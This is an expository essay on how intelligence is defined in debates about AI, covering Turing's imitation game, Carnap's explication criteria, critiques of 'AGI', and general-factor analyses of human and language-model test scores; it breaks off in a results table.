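# Definitions of intelligence in the debate about AI

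## What a definition of intelligence is for

In everyday use, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the middle of that century, but neither group has agreed on a definition. The lack of an agreed definition matters more now that people also use the word for machines.

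In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego claimed in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). "We have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", they wrote, in a passage that the philosophy site Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Part of their evidence comes from a Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages and has to tell a machine from a person. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine*, they rely on a March 2025 study in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans.

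One reply to the comment accepts the reported behaviour but rejects the conclusion. On this view, it is not fair to compare a person and a language model by their outputs alone. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people formed the concept, whereas engineers built the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and know the principle on which it runs. More transcripts would probably not change either side's mind, since both already agree about what GPT-4.5 typed. They disagree about whether intelligence depends only on what a system does or also on how it comes to do it, and no experiment can answer that until somebody defines the word.

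### A century without agreement

The debate over how to define intelligence is older than computers. After the First World War, writers in American newspapers and magazines argued over the intelligence tests that psychologists had given to army recruits. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) wrote that such a test did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length, because people had learned to isolate length and weight but not intelligence.

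In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring (1923) observed that when a very large number of people take a test, their scores differ widely, but hardly change when they take it again. The differences between individuals also stay approximately the same on another test. Boring proposed to name whatever was stable by the procedure that revealed it: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a provisional starting point, "a narrow definition" to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often repeat the line as a joke at psychology's expense. He also regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word.

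Boring's sentence is a purely operational definition, meaning one that specifies which measurement determines whether, or how far, a thing has a property. Most other definitions of intelligence describe the ability itself. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems".

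The newsletter Notes from the Circus, retelling this, says that no two of the definitions quite agreed. Legg and Hutter concluded nearly the opposite. They thought that many of the definitions meant the same thing in different words, and they identified some recurring features. In these definitions, intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, relates to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they had already turned into a formula called universal intelligence.

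Their list only partly supports the claim that the definitions overlap. Lewis Terman's entry, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions neither a goal nor an environment. The emphasis also differs by source. Nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers contain some form of the word "goal", but none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups does. Some form of "learn" appears in 12 of the dictionary-and-group entries and in only two from AI researchers. Word counts are crude evidence, but they suggest that the two communities meant somewhat different things by "intelligence".

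### Turing's substitution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing declined to define the terms in the question "Can machines think?" If ordinary usage fixed their meaning, he wrote, the answer would have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one that was "closely related to it" and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words".

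Turing's replacement is a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another, and they communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator has to work out which of the two is the woman. The man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper he restates the question with a digital computer taking the man's part and a man taking the woman's. The typed questions can cover subjects such as arithmetic, chess or sonnets, and the machine's appearance doesn't count against it.

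Commentators often call Turing's imitation game the first operational definition in AI. That is a reasonable description of his approach, but Turing himself wrote of a "criterion" and did not claim that everything that thinks would pass. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it can be set aside if a machine does play well. Passing therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failing leaves the question open, whereas a full operational definition would settle it in both cases.

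Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He believed the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". GPT-4.5 did much better than he predicted, though about 25 years later. His expectation about contradiction has held up less well, since Chen and colleagues were contradicted.

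### Explication and its four criteria

Turing replaced a vague question with a sharper one without saying much about what makes such a replacement good. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed that problem at length the same year in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one and judging the result by its usefulness. The first step is to make clear, with examples and counterexamples, which use of the old word is meant ("true" as in a true sentence, for example, not a true friend). The second is to lay down rules for the new concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains that an explication is never simply correct, only better or worse than its rivals for a given purpose, because no exact concept can perfectly match a vague one.

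Carnap's standard example is "fish". The everyday word once included whales, and it works well for a fishmonger. Zoologists needed a different concept, which Carnap called *piscis*. Georg Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) simplifies its definition to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales because they are warm-blooded.

Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

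- Similarity to ordinary use: the new concept can stand in for the old one in most cases. *Piscis* still covers trout and herring, and Carnap allowed considerable differences, whales among them.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept and connect it to other scientific concepts, as "vertebrate" does here.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps people to state many general laws. Zoologists can generalise about how fish breathe and breed much more easily once they leave out an animal that breathes air and suckles its young.
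- Simplicity: this comes last, and chooses between candidates that already do well on the other criteria.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

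Explication can also change what sort of concept a word expresses. "Warm" classifies things as warm or not, "warmer than" ranks them, and "25 degrees" gives their temperature as a number. Similarly, some proposed definitions of intelligence would classify a system as intelligent or not, some would only rank systems, and some would measure how intelligent each one is. A ranking is not enough to support an argument that requires a quantity.

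In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) applies the four criteria to intelligence. He takes similarity to rule out definitions that an average person would fail, that make non-human intelligence impossible by fiat, or that count every sorting program as intelligent. Exactness rules out relying on "mind" or "thinking" without defining them first. A fruitful definition helps people building a system decide which features of human intelligence they need to reproduce and which they can leave out. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) shows why similarity matters with a deliberately silly definition of intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. However well it met the other criteria, this definition would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

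These four criteria apply to every proposal below. As Wang concedes, they conflict with one another, and researchers weight them subjectively. So two people could agree on how well a definition meets each criterion and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Fruitfulness is also hard to judge in advance, since it depends on laws that nobody has found yet.

The philosopher Peter Strawson's deeper objection was that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", because the original puzzle was about the old concept. Carnap replied that many such puzzles arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, and disappear once somebody states them precisely. His reply seems right for a zoologist who uses *piscis* strictly in its defined sense. It is less reassuring when the new concept keeps the old name and readers slip back to the old meaning. Boring described this happening when army psychologists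 reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public took fright at being "a nation of fourteen-year-olds". The figure meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age. Boring pointed out that skill and knowledge presumably go on accumulating throughout adult life.

Carnap's work on probability suggests another reason why arguments about a word don't get resolved. He found that scholars who attacked each other's definitions of "probability" were often defining different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often an event happens in the long run. Both concepts were useful, and neither was a faulty version of the other. Competing definitions of intelligence may also describe different concepts that are each useful.

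### The working vocabulary

Many of the proposals refer to an agent, which is a system that observes and acts, and its environment, which is whatever it observes and acts on. Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by the sequence of things it perceives, the internal states it passes through and the actions it takes. A simple example is a machine Turing used to explain computers. A wheel clicks through three positions, one per second, unless someone holds it from outside with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The lever's setting is what the machine perceives, the wheel's position is its internal state, and lighting the lamp is its action. Nobody would call this machine intelligent, so being an agent in this sense is not enough to make a system intelligent.

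A bit is the information needed to pick out one of two equally likely possibilities, so two bits pick out one of four and three bits one of eight. In general, choosing among *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 1.6 bits for the wheel's three positions. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. The billion bits in Turing's forecast are equal to 125 megabytes.

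Skill is how well a system performs a given task now, however it came to do so, while learning ability is how readily it acquires new skills. A person can be skilled but slow to learn. Boring mentions some competent surgeons whose value the army did not doubt, but who scored low on its intelligence tests. Boring, who compared intelligence to power in physics (work done in a given time), took the scores to mean that they had become competent relatively late. An examiner who watched them operate would have learned about their skill but almost nothing about how long they had taken to acquire it.

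Data efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose 100 points lie on a straight line and a learner has to give the height of each one. A learner that only memorises must see all 100. A learner that assumes a straight line from the start can work out the rest from two points, so it is fifty times as data-efficient on this task.

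That assumption is a prior, something built into a learner before it sees any data on the task. The prior accounts for the whole fiftyfold advantage here. If the points had lain on a curve, the same prior would have led the learner confidently to wrong answers, and the memoriser would have done better. Comparing how much data two learners used therefore reveals little about their learning ability unless one also knows their priors.

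The last concept, Kolmogorov complexity, measures how much pattern there is in an object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. For example, the Python instruction `print("01"*500)` produces a string of 1,000 binary digits by repeating "01" 500 times. The instruction has 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits a character. If the 1,000 digits come from tosses of a fair coin instead, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string.

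There are 2 to the power of 1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2 to the power of 990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. The length of the shortest program that produces a string, called its Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length, but a failed search for a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

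## The case that the word is too vague or too loaded to use

Some people in the debate would rather drop the word "intelligence" than define it. Others object to phrases built on it, such as "human-level intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine as broadly capable as a person. Their reasons differ. Someone who thinks the word has an ugly history may still think it names something real, while others may object only that it explains nothing.

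### Does the word refer to anything definite?

Asked in surveys when machines will reach human-level intelligence, some AI researchers reject the question. *What is Intelligence?*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes three such replies from more than a decade ago. Pat Hayes, a past president of a leading association of AI researchers, did not accept the notion "as meaningful". William Uther thought the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy thought the concept was not "well formed". All three were objecting to "human-level", so their replies don't settle whether "intelligence" is any clearer on its own.

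Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, writes in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that no concept in mathematics or computer science lets anyone prove theorems about intelligence, put limits on it or test for it. He also thinks that what the word refers to keeps changing. Compilers, which translate code into instructions a machine can run, once counted as AI, and Adams suspects that people stop calling a process intelligent once they understand it.

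Adams would rather argue about hardness. In computational complexity theory, a problem is hard if there are strong reasons to doubt that any program could solve it efficiently. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion round trips. There are better methods than trying them all, but nobody has found one whose running time stays manageable on every list as the lists get longer.

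Hardness is a useful concept, but it describes problems, and people who talk about intelligence usually want to compare solvers. A delivery company needs a short route, not proof that it is the shortest, so one program can be much more useful to it than another even though the hardness results apply to both. Adams himself compares solvers in the same essay when he calls Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, "a lot smarter and more prescient than almost all of us". He would presumably say that this is the everyday sense of the word, which seems fair, but then readers can learn something from the everyday sense without a theorem behind it.

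In June 2026 a management researcher in Mexico connected the dispute over AGI with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's argument, made in the 1950s, that some concepts are "essentially contested". Gallie meant that competent speakers will go on disagreeing about how to apply these concepts however much they learn about the facts. His examples came from areas such as politics and art. Two people who both understand the word "democracy" can agree about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities. Calling a country democratic also praises it, so each has a reason to defend the definition that fits what they value.

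Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds several of the same features in "intelligence". It is a term of praise, what it describes has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit, because Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, a case they all accept. Ordinary human beings look like a reasonable candidate for that exemplar.

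If the comparison holds, more evidence about what machines can do won't end the dispute by itself. Aguilera Briones, for example, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five kinds of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a ladder of capability levels, on psychological testing or on efficiency in learning new skills. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without data on whether machines were replacing workers.

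Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing, grouping and scoring the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may already be out of date. That also weakens the prediction, because if machines keep improving, one could eventually pass under all five kinds of definition, and evidence would then settle most of the practical question. The people who still disagreed would be those whose definition requires something besides performance, such as consciousness or a human-like way of thinking.

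MIRI answers the researchers who rejected the question by arguing that a vague term can still be useful. People have talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s, and engineers have improved them, without agreement on what counts as one. For example, it is not obvious whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States.

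The comparison is a little too favourable to "intelligence". People who disagree about intelligence often want different scales, whereas people who disagreed about self-driving cars mostly shared one, roughly how much of the driving the car does without help, and disagreed about where on it to draw the line. Aguilera Briones makes this point about three prominent approaches to AGI, which measure "three quantities": levels of performance, resemblance to an educated adult's abilities, and efficiency of learning.

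Like Carnap, Aguilera Briones would judge each definition by its purpose. A definition that triggers a law or a contract clause has to produce the same result whoever applies it. Some false alarms are acceptable in one that triggers safety precautions, and one that only helps people talk to each other can be fairly loose. This approach seems a better response to vagueness than avoiding the word, though it means giving up on a single definition for every purpose.

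### "Because it is more intelligent"

A second complaint concerns how people use the word in explanations. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous forum writer XiXiDu objects to saying, for example, that an AI would have an advantage over people because of its superior intelligence. XiXiDu argues that someone who hears this feels they have learned something but can make no new predictions about what the AI will do.

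XiXiDu suggests two tests. The first is to delete the word "intelligence". "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology", which seems to lose nothing. The second is to replace the word with "magic". If a forecast about superhuman magic is as informative as the original, "intelligence" was not explaining anything. XiXiDu accepts talk of a machine "thinking about" a problem as long as the speaker then specifies the algorithm, such as a particular procedure for sorting a list.

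The best reply came from a commenter on the essay, who compared "intelligent" with "fast". "The cheetah won because it was fast" rules out a head start or lazy competitors, even though it doesn't explain how the cheetah's muscles work. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. An explanation can therefore be informative without describing the lowest-level mechanism.

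Another commenter replied that luck is much harder to rule out than numbers or weapons. Suppose a general wins four battles in a row, each of which an ordinary general would win half the time. An ordinary general would win all four one time in sixteen. If a skilled general always wins, and skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the odds after four victories are 16 to 1 in favour of skill, or about 94%. But if only one general in a hundred has that sort of skill, the chance that this one does is only about 14%. People also tend to hear about generals because they have won, so an impressive record is weaker evidence than it looks.

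Still, the two explanations predict different things. A skilled general should win the fifth battle too, whereas a lucky one has an even chance. So XiXiDu goes too far in claiming that "intelligence" never predicts anything. The objection is much stronger against forecasts about machines that nobody has built, because they have no record from which to estimate their ability. Nor can anyone infer from the word how such a machine would invent nanotechnology, or whether anyone could.

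Two commenters disagreed about whether calling something intelligent helps predict how well it will do outside the original domain. The one who defended the word pointed out that a dog would make a terrible general, however much military theory someone read to it, and would also make a terrible chess player, mathematician or chef. He expected a being far more intelligent than humans to have a similarly broad advantage over them. His opponent thought that skill in war had little in common with skill at chess, and that above a certain level extra intelligence might bring few gains.

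Psychologists have a statistical version of the same idea, the general factor (*g*), which captures the shared part of people's scores on many different mental tests. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes using *g* only as shorthand for the fact that the scores correlate, which is more cautious than treating it as their cause. On that reading, a high *g* doesn't explain how someone solved the problems, but it does support a guess about how they will do on the next test.

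### Values and a history of ranking people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a different concern, that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. A doctor who calls somebody healthy reports facts about the body and also implies that its condition is good. Similarly, whoever writes an intelligence test has to decide which abilities are valuable enough to count as intelligence.

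Such decisions affect the people who take the tests. Lippmann attacked the American army's tests in 1922, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount later criticisms of intelligence testing as racist and ableist. Critics argue that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups more than others, and that standardised tests ignore how disabled people manage in ordinary social life.

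Definitions of AGI involve similar choices. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which doesn't count looking after one's own children. Researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, but acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and sticking to facts. In Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' reading, the two researchers treated arithmetic as one of the less important parts without giving a reason.

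Even the choice to define intelligence as success at achieving goals depends on values. Under that definition, a machine that made paperclips with great skill and pursued no other goal would count as highly intelligent. Another definition could require the machine to judge whether its goal was worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that the choice between these definitions affects whether engineers try to build machines that only carry out instructions or machines that can object to them.

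None of this shows that "intelligence" refers to nothing. Leprosy has a terrible history of stigma, which is why many doctors now call it Hansen's disease, but both names refer to the same bacterial infection. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning, turned out not to exist, even though the theory was not used to rank people. The history of intelligence testing may be a good reason to choose another word, or to keep the tests out of certain decisions. But a critic who claims that there is nothing to measure needs a separate argument, for example that the correlations behind *g* have several unrelated causes.

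Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't call for dropping the word. They write that they "don't see value-laden assumptions as a flaw", and want developers to state their assumptions and give the people affected a say in them. Using another word would not remove the problem. Someone who measures "capability" instead still has to decide whether looking after children counts, and whether it counts for more than arithmetic. Once they have decided, whether a particular machine can do arithmetic is a factual question.

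### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general", not to "intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they don't have the memory to search enough possible lines of play.

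Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, so in principle it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

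LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, that the existing definitions are inadequate, and that the field should aim at something else. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not difficult to write a program that plays much better. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people can't perceive most of what they are bad at.

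They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, their limited time, memory and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has to cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, just as almost no string of coin tosses has one, and the only way to learn a rule without a pattern is to memorise its answer for every combination.

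No finite machine could be general by that standard either. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet, since a laptop is also approximately a Turing machine and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Most people who call human intelligence general probably mean something in between, that the same brain can learn plumbing, medicine or algebra. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as circular, because people who argue this way define generality by human activities and then conclude that humans are general. But "general" often means "over a wide range" rather than "over everything", as in "general hospital".

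Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject seven entries in a table on those grounds. They call Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can, inconsistent because it is presented as general but covers only human cognitive tasks. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition appears in the table twice, and they reject it as inconsistent where it is listed under a different paper's name and as impossible to assess where it is listed under OpenAI's.

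One argument that true generality is infeasible relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average gives equal weight to every problem, and almost all possible problems are patternless. The theorem implies much less about a learner that only has to cope with a world with patterns.

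They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so the best system for predicting protein structures would be different from the best one for folding laundry. They also think the goal favours self-supervised learning, which trains on data without human labels, and world models, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions.

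LeCun has an interest in that conclusion. He left Meta and launched a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, that aims to build systems based on world models, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Aguilera Briones recommends recording such interests for every proposed definition, without treating them as evidence that the definition is wrong.

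SAI has some of the same problems as the definitions it is meant to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues admit they have not defined "utility", so somebody still has to decide which tasks matter. An examiner would also have to choose tasks for measuring how quickly a system learns, and "any task humans can do" is just as open-ended as the list that made OpenAI's definition impossible to assess. The result would depend on the system's priors as well.

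LeCun's disagreement with Hassabis may also be mostly verbal. In the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a participant observes that LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he said of AGI "I hate that term" and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. Like SAI, his other substitute, this term drops "general" and keeps "intelligence", which also suggests that the disagreement is mostly about wording.

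### What each argument would rule out

If "intelligence" has no settled reference, people could keep using the word, but they should say which definition they are using when they announce that machines have or haven't reached AGI. XiXiDu's argument would rule out "because it is more intelligent" as the last step of an explanation or forecast, though the word could still summarize somebody's record. The argument from values would rule out presenting any one ranking of people or machines as neutral, and the history might justify changing the name. LeCun's argument would only rule out using "general" to mean "over everything".

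The idea of a single scale of intelligence is easier to challenge than the use of the word. A single scale is hard to defend if competing definitions measure different quantities, or if the ranking depends on which abilities are counted. Both problems would be much less serious if abilities were strongly correlated, because most reasonable choices would then put people, or machines, in roughly the same order.

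## The case that the word is useful because abilities go together

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, defends the word "intelligence" without defining it in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was answering the charge that anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion, in which machines make themselves ever more capable, must believe in a mystical essence of intelligence. He thinks the word, like other fuzzy words, is useful if the things it covers tend to occur together.

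### A concept as a bundle of correlations

Alexander's example is strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" summarizes many claims, including that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and that he has a firmer grip. People don't bother to list these claims because they are nearly always all true or all false. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, the word "strength" would be useless. Alexander also thinks the word has limits. Tyson might win at boxing while Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, in which case there is no fact about which of them is stronger overall. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven may have no answer.

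Alexander reports that scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and that grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. A correlation of 1 means that one score can be predicted exactly from the other, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other. If SAT scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 means that the better of two randomly chosen students at maths has about a 76% chance of also doing better on the verbal part. The equivalent chance for grip strength in the two hands is about 77%.

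The comparison is striking because gripping with the left hand and gripping with the right are almost the same task, while algebra and reading are not. But the two parts of the SAT also have a lot in common, since both are timed written tests that students prepare for at school. A correlation also depends on who takes the test, so the figure of 0.72 for SAT candidates may not hold for other groups.

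Even when two abilities are highly correlated, a person can be much better at one than the other. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Some professors at the local university would probably score higher, which suggests that chess and other mental abilities are only loosely connected. But Kasparov was selected purely for chess and still scored in about the top 1% of the population, so the connection also seems quite strong. Alexander accepts both conclusions.

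He explains these correlations by ordinary shared causes. Age, health and exercise affect every muscle, and schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead affect many mental abilities. He extends the argument to animals and machines. Humans beat chimpanzees at both parts of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both. These examples are weaker evidence, because the gaps are so large that almost any test would produce the same order. They show little about whether abilities go together among more closely matched competitors, and the SAT is also a test of things humans do.

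Alexander also claims that the idea has been fruitful, in roughly Carnap's sense. In the 2000s and 2010s, many researchers thought that relying on general intelligence was like building a car out of horsepower, and they wanted to add specialist knowledge from linguistics and neuroscience. OpenAI instead trained bigger networks on more data, and the networks improved at many tasks at once. Researchers could have done this without the word "intelligence", but someone who expected abilities to improve together would have been more inclined to try it.

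### Using a word before anyone can define it

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make an argument much like MIRI's earlier one about self-driving cars. In the last thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains accounts for this, and they think it is useful to have a name for it before anyone understands it. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. They use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, mainly predicting and steering the world, whatever process inside it is responsible. A machine that did excellent science thousands of times faster than people would change the world even if critics denied that it was truly intelligent.

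The comparison with fire is less helpful in disputed cases. Nearly everyone agrees about which things are on fire, but Chen and colleagues disagreed with their critics about whether existing AI models are intelligent.

The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't show that the difference is a single ability. Humans with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without chemistry, so part of the difference must come from writing and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that chimpanzees with access to a library still couldn't do chemistry. That seems right, but chimpanzees might lack many separate abilities rather than one general ability.

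### How to extract a general factor

Psychologists study whether intelligence is one ability or many by looking at how test scores vary together. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores (how much scores differ from person to person).

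An invented example shows where such percentages come from. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and the scores correlate as follows:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first step is to rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The next is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. In this table, each test's correlations with the other three have the same total, so each test gets a weight of one half. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of the total of all 16 entries, or 9.6 ÷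 4 = 2.4. This weighted sum is called the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.4 of the total variance of 4, or 60%.

The second-largest component adds the two verbal scores and subtracts the two mathematical ones, so it separates people who are better with words from people who are better with numbers. It accounts for 20% of the variance, and the last two components account for 10% each. If verbal and mathematical scores were unrelated, every 0.4 in the table would be 0. There would then be one verbal component and one mathematical component, each with 40% of the variance, and no general component. So with only a few tests, a large first component is not enough to establish a general factor, because the correlations between different kinds of test also have to be positive.

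Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components are real. It keeps only those larger than random data of the same size would produce. Many also prefer factor analysis to principal components analysis. Factor analysis sets aside the variance peculiar to each test and divides up only the variance the tests share, so its percentages of shared variance can't be compared directly with the percentages of total variance from principal components analysis.

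None of this establishes that a single capacity causes the pattern, since Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it can arise without one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The first component of four such tests would account for more than 60% of the variance, although no single ability is involved in everything. Later researchers suggested that abilities might also correlate because they help each other develop, as when learning to read helps a child learn maths.

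Defenders of *g* point out that sets of tests put together independently yield general factors that correlate above 0.95 with one another, and that *g* predicts education and job performance. This is good evidence that the pattern is not a quirk of one set of tests. But we would expect the same if Thomson were right, because any large collection of tests would draw on nearly all of the small abilities. Alexander's argument depends only on the correlations, so for his purpose it doesn't matter who is right.

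### General factors in AI models

The same method works on AI models if each model counts as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a test. The early results conflicted. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a strong general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the general factor's share of the variance as 65.6%, and Krakauer gives 66%. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that such studies conflict because their results depend on which models and tests the researchers included.

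Studies from 2026 have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models and reports that all ten benchmarks depend heavily on a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from July 2026 and includes benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, so it calculates variance shares on smaller groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks.

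| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, largest group | 42 | 4 | 90% |
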